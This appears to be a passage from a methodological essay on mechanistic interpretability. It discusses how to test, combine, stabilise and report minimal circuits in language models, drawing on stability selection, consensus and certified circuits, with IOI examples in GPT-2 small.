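The uniqueness test for monotone criteria described earlier is a more direct check. It removes each member of the found set by itself from the full model, which would take only minutes for the 443-edge IOI circuit at ACDC's speed.

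The check also shows which component to test first in the next pass. One test and one extra pass can therefore find the 99-part route, which would take 299 randomly ordered passes to find with 95% probability.

Researchers often run a different test that removes each member from the circuit rather than from the full model. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe this as a minimality condition in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. The circuit {a, b} passes this test even though the full model still works without b.

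Under any criterion, if the behaviour survives without b, the remaining components are a sufficient set, so they must contain a minimal set without b. If the behaviour stops and the criterion is not monotone, b may be indispensable, or removing it may have let another component interfere, as in the earlier suppressor example.

Some faithfulness scores are far from monotone in circuit size. Wu and colleagues scored circuits of increasing size on a single prompt, using a measure where 0 is perfect. The score was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. The measure divides the circuit's effect by the full model's, so the score can become very large when the full model's effect is close to zero. For example, if the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.81, the score is 80, although the two effects differ by only 0.8.

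They suggest giving each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger size. With this correction, the 31-edge circuit also scores about 80. The corrected score never gets worse as the circuit grows, but it covers only circuits built by adding edges in one ranked order. Adding edges in a different order could still make the circuit worse.

A researcher can check whether the criterion is monotone by adding random groups of components to the found set and testing whether the enlarged set still passes. One failure proves the criterion is not monotone. Repeated passes make the uniqueness test more credible but do not prove that it is valid.

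### Forbidding what the search has found

To find an alternative, a researcher can search again while forbidding members of the first set one at a time, starting with those that the full model can do without. Forbidding the whole set at once would miss alternatives that overlap with it. Each new search takes about as much computation as the first.

A search can also penalise reuse instead of forbidding it, as Chen and colleagues did in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. But if the search finds no alternative, the optimiser may just have missed one.

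If the criterion is monotone, a researcher can prove that a list of minimal sets is complete. Suppose the list contains {a, b} and {a, c, d}. The minimal groups that include at least one member of each set are {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}. If removing each of these groups on its own from the full system stops the behaviour, there are no other minimal sets.

To see why, suppose there were another minimal set, N. It could not contain either set on the list, so it would lack at least one member of each. The missing components would include one of the three groups. Removing that group would leave all of N on, so the behaviour would continue.

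Three tests are enough in this example, but the two low-overlap IOI circuits described earlier give about 1.27 million groups to test. Even if every removal stopped the behaviour, the list might be incomplete, because the criterion is not monotone in GPT-2.

### Combining several sets

Researchers who have several sets may be tempted to combine them into one. In the five-component example, the resulting set includes *a* under every possible order, *b* under two-thirds of the orders, and *c* and *d* under one-third. The table shows the results of the usual rules for combining sets.

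| Rule | Result | Sufficient? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep components in every set (intersection) | {a} | No | Leaves out both ways of completing the task |
| Keep components in any set (union) | {a, b, c, d} | Yes | Is not minimal and hides which parts are alternatives |
| Keep components in more than half of the results | {a, b} | Yes | Hides the route through c and d |
| Keep components in at least 90% of the results | {a} | No | Same as the intersection |

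The union of the subsets found is guaranteed to meet the criterion only if the criterion is monotone. A majority vote is also unreliable. If meeting the criterion requires a and any one of three interchangeable components, each of the three would appear in a third of the results, and the vote would return only {a}, which does not meet the criterion.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) use this kind of voting in *Stability Selection*. They run a variable selection method on many random samples of half the data and keep the variables it selects in a large share of them. They recommend a cut-off between 60% and 90% and find that 100 samples are usually enough. For the lasso with more variables than observations, this takes about 25 times as much computation as one fit on all the data.

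Their method limits the expected number of irrelevant variables it selects to:

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of variables, q is the average number selected from each sample, and π is the cut-off. With 1,000 variables, an average of 28 selected and a cut-off of 90%, the limit is about one irrelevant variable. The proof assumes that the irrelevant variables are all equally likely to be selected and that the original method does no worse than guessing. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) showed that the limit holds even with a single split if both halves are used.

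Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 4,088 bacterial genes after scrambling the values of all but six. Only three of the six stood out from the scrambled genes with the ordinary lasso, compared with at least four with stability selection. All six stood out when they also varied the penalty on each gene at random. Varying the penalties changes which variables have an advantage in each run, as shuffling a removal order does.

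The guarantee covers irrelevant variables that the method selects, but not relevant ones that it misses. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) demonstrates the problem with ten weaker variables and ten noisy copies of one important hidden variable. The lasso tends to choose one copy at random in each sample, so each copy is selected in only a small share of the samples. Many of the weaker variables then rank above every copy, even though any copy would be a better predictor.

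One proposal is to count how often the method selects at least one member of a group of similar variables, and to use a weighted average of the group. This works well for near-duplicates if the researcher can identify the groups. It does not work for b and the pair c and d, because b can act alone but neither c nor d can.

Still, counting groups of components recovers information that individual frequencies lose. In the five-component example, every result contains b or c, and b or d, but none contains both b and c. A table of complete sets and their frequencies preserves this information, so it is more useful than a list of scores for single components.

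*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies voting to circuits. For one prompt, it calculates each connection's influence, then prunes the resulting graph with several combinations of thresholds. Connections that survive every pruning form the consensus circuit. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the consensus was about 40 times smaller than the union of the pruned graphs, and the extra steps added only 5.5% to the running time.

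Agreement across thresholds is meaningless if each stricter setting only removes more connections, because the consensus is then just the strictest result. This happened on all 50 Gemma prompts with three nested settings. Parekh therefore combined strict limits on units with loose limits on connections, and vice versa. With nine such settings, the consensus matched the result from a single setting on only eight prompts.

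Parekh tested the consensus on 20 prompts by replacing its units' values with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the model's output 57% as far towards the other answer as replacing the values of every unit in the union did. Replacing the values of the same number of random units moved it 20% as far. The consensus therefore includes important units but leaves out much of what influences the answer.

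CIRCUS labels connections that survive in fewer than half the settings as noise. Applied to random removal orders in the five-component example, this rule would reject c and d, which together form a complete alternative to b. A component can have a low frequency because it does nothing or because it has substitutes, and further tests are needed to determine which.

### Reducing noise

More precise estimates can remove differences that come from the sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. The effect of a typical edge varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the faster EAP estimates, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

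They then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit with EAP-IG each time. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrases. These averages are not directly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out one of the tasks.

Many of the circuits also performed poorly. Under resampling, they disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. In one comparison of search settings for IOI, the overlap fell to 0.071, which corresponds to a nine-edge and a six-edge circuit sharing one edge. But the circuits in that comparison had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time. Differences between circuits that do not work are little evidence of how many working circuits there are, so a stability score should be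 reported with an accuracy score.

CEAP, the better edge-scoring method from Wu and colleagues' resampling experiment, reduces this noise. Both CEAP and EAP-IG change the input gradually from the matched prompt to the original. CEAP multiplies an edge's change at each step by the slope of the output at that step, while EAP-IG multiplies the edge's total change by the average slope.

Suppose an edge's value rises by 0.9 while the slope is 1, and then by 0.1 while the slope is 5. The output rises by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1 by the average slope of 3, which gives 3. This is higher because it weights both slopes equally, even though the edge's value rose by only 0.1 while the slope was 5.

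Wu and colleagues prove that if an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by how much switching off each one would change the output. CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG, which can get this ranking wrong. The proof assumes that effects add up, so it does not apply to backups, where removing one component changes the effect of another.

Another approach is to discard edges with uncertain scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a filter that recalculates the scores on resampled prompts and keeps edges whose confidence interval lies clearly on one side of a threshold. However, the formula for the interval divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of resamples, so the interval narrows as resamples are added. With enough of them, an edge passes whenever its average is beyond the threshold, however much its score varies.

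Changing how the model is trained might address the cause of inconsistent explanations, instead of changing how they are measured. Wu and colleagues tested models trained to use few connections, to see whether this made them use the same circuit for differently worded prompts. Circuits for different wordings did overlap more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The models may have been reusing components for different purposes.

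### Certifying a circuit

*Certified Circuits* guarantees that small changes to the data will not change the result. The procedure deletes each example with a fixed probability, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It decides whether to include or exclude a component only when nearly every run agrees. Undecided components are left out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers any combination of up to r additions, deletions and replacements in the dataset, where:

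r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(d), rounded down

Here τ is the required share of runs and d is the probability of deleting an example. With the paper's usual settings for images, τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, r is 1. The largest r in the paper is 59. Reaching that value at the same τ would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset. The guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

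The 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one, because the program stores and reuses the calculations for each example. A method such as ACDC would probably gain much less from this, since each of its decisions depends on earlier ones.

On IOI, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG, and both were 100% accurate. The certified circuit still has about 4,200 edges, so it may be far from minimal.

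For images, certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. But the test runs each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. The circuits may be good detectors, but they do not reproduce what the network does, since they gave a different answer from it on at least 87% of those photographs.

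### Stable results can still be incomplete

Certification protects against changes in the data but not against an arbitrary removal order. Suppose a researcher applies it to greedy removal and always uses the order e, d, c, b, a. If every sample of prompts produces the same behaviour, all 1,000 runs return {a, b}. The procedure then certifies that a and b are in the circuit and that c and d are out. This correctly describes what the search will return, but it misses the system's second route.

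A fixed order gives the same minimal subset on every run, even if the order is arbitrary. Shuffling the order makes the result less stable but reveals other minimal subsets. A drop in overlap after shuffling is therefore useful information, and a method that hides it does not make the explanation more accurate.

Stable circuits also do not guarantee stable conclusions. In Mahale's analyses of IOI, the choice of evaluation metric explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, while the combination of ablation and reference prompts explained 78.8%. Yet fixing the metric reduced disagreement between the conclusions more than fixing any other setting, and fixing the ablation reduced it by only three percentage points. Researchers should vary their settings and check how both the edges and the conclusion change.

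Mahale also fixed the analysis plan and the rule for accepting a claim before running the main experiment, which guards against choosing the most convenient result afterwards.

### What to report

Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines that auditors can use, but warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. A report of a minimal set should state:

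- **The test:** the components, anything that always stayed on, the prompts, the ablation, the criterion and the tolerance.
- **The search:** the removal order or ranking, the rule for breaking ties, and the number of orders and random seeds.
- **All the results:** every distinct set, with its size, its accuracy and how often the search returned it.
- **Removal tests:** what happens when each member is removed from the set, and when each is removed from the full model.
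- **Monotonicity:** whether adding components to the set ever made it fail.
- **Alternatives:** which components later searches had to avoid, and what those searches found.
- **Sensitivity:** how the set and the conclusion change with new prompts, another ablation and another metric.
- **The claim:** whether the evidence shows that the set is sufficient, that the model needs it, or that it is the only mechanism.
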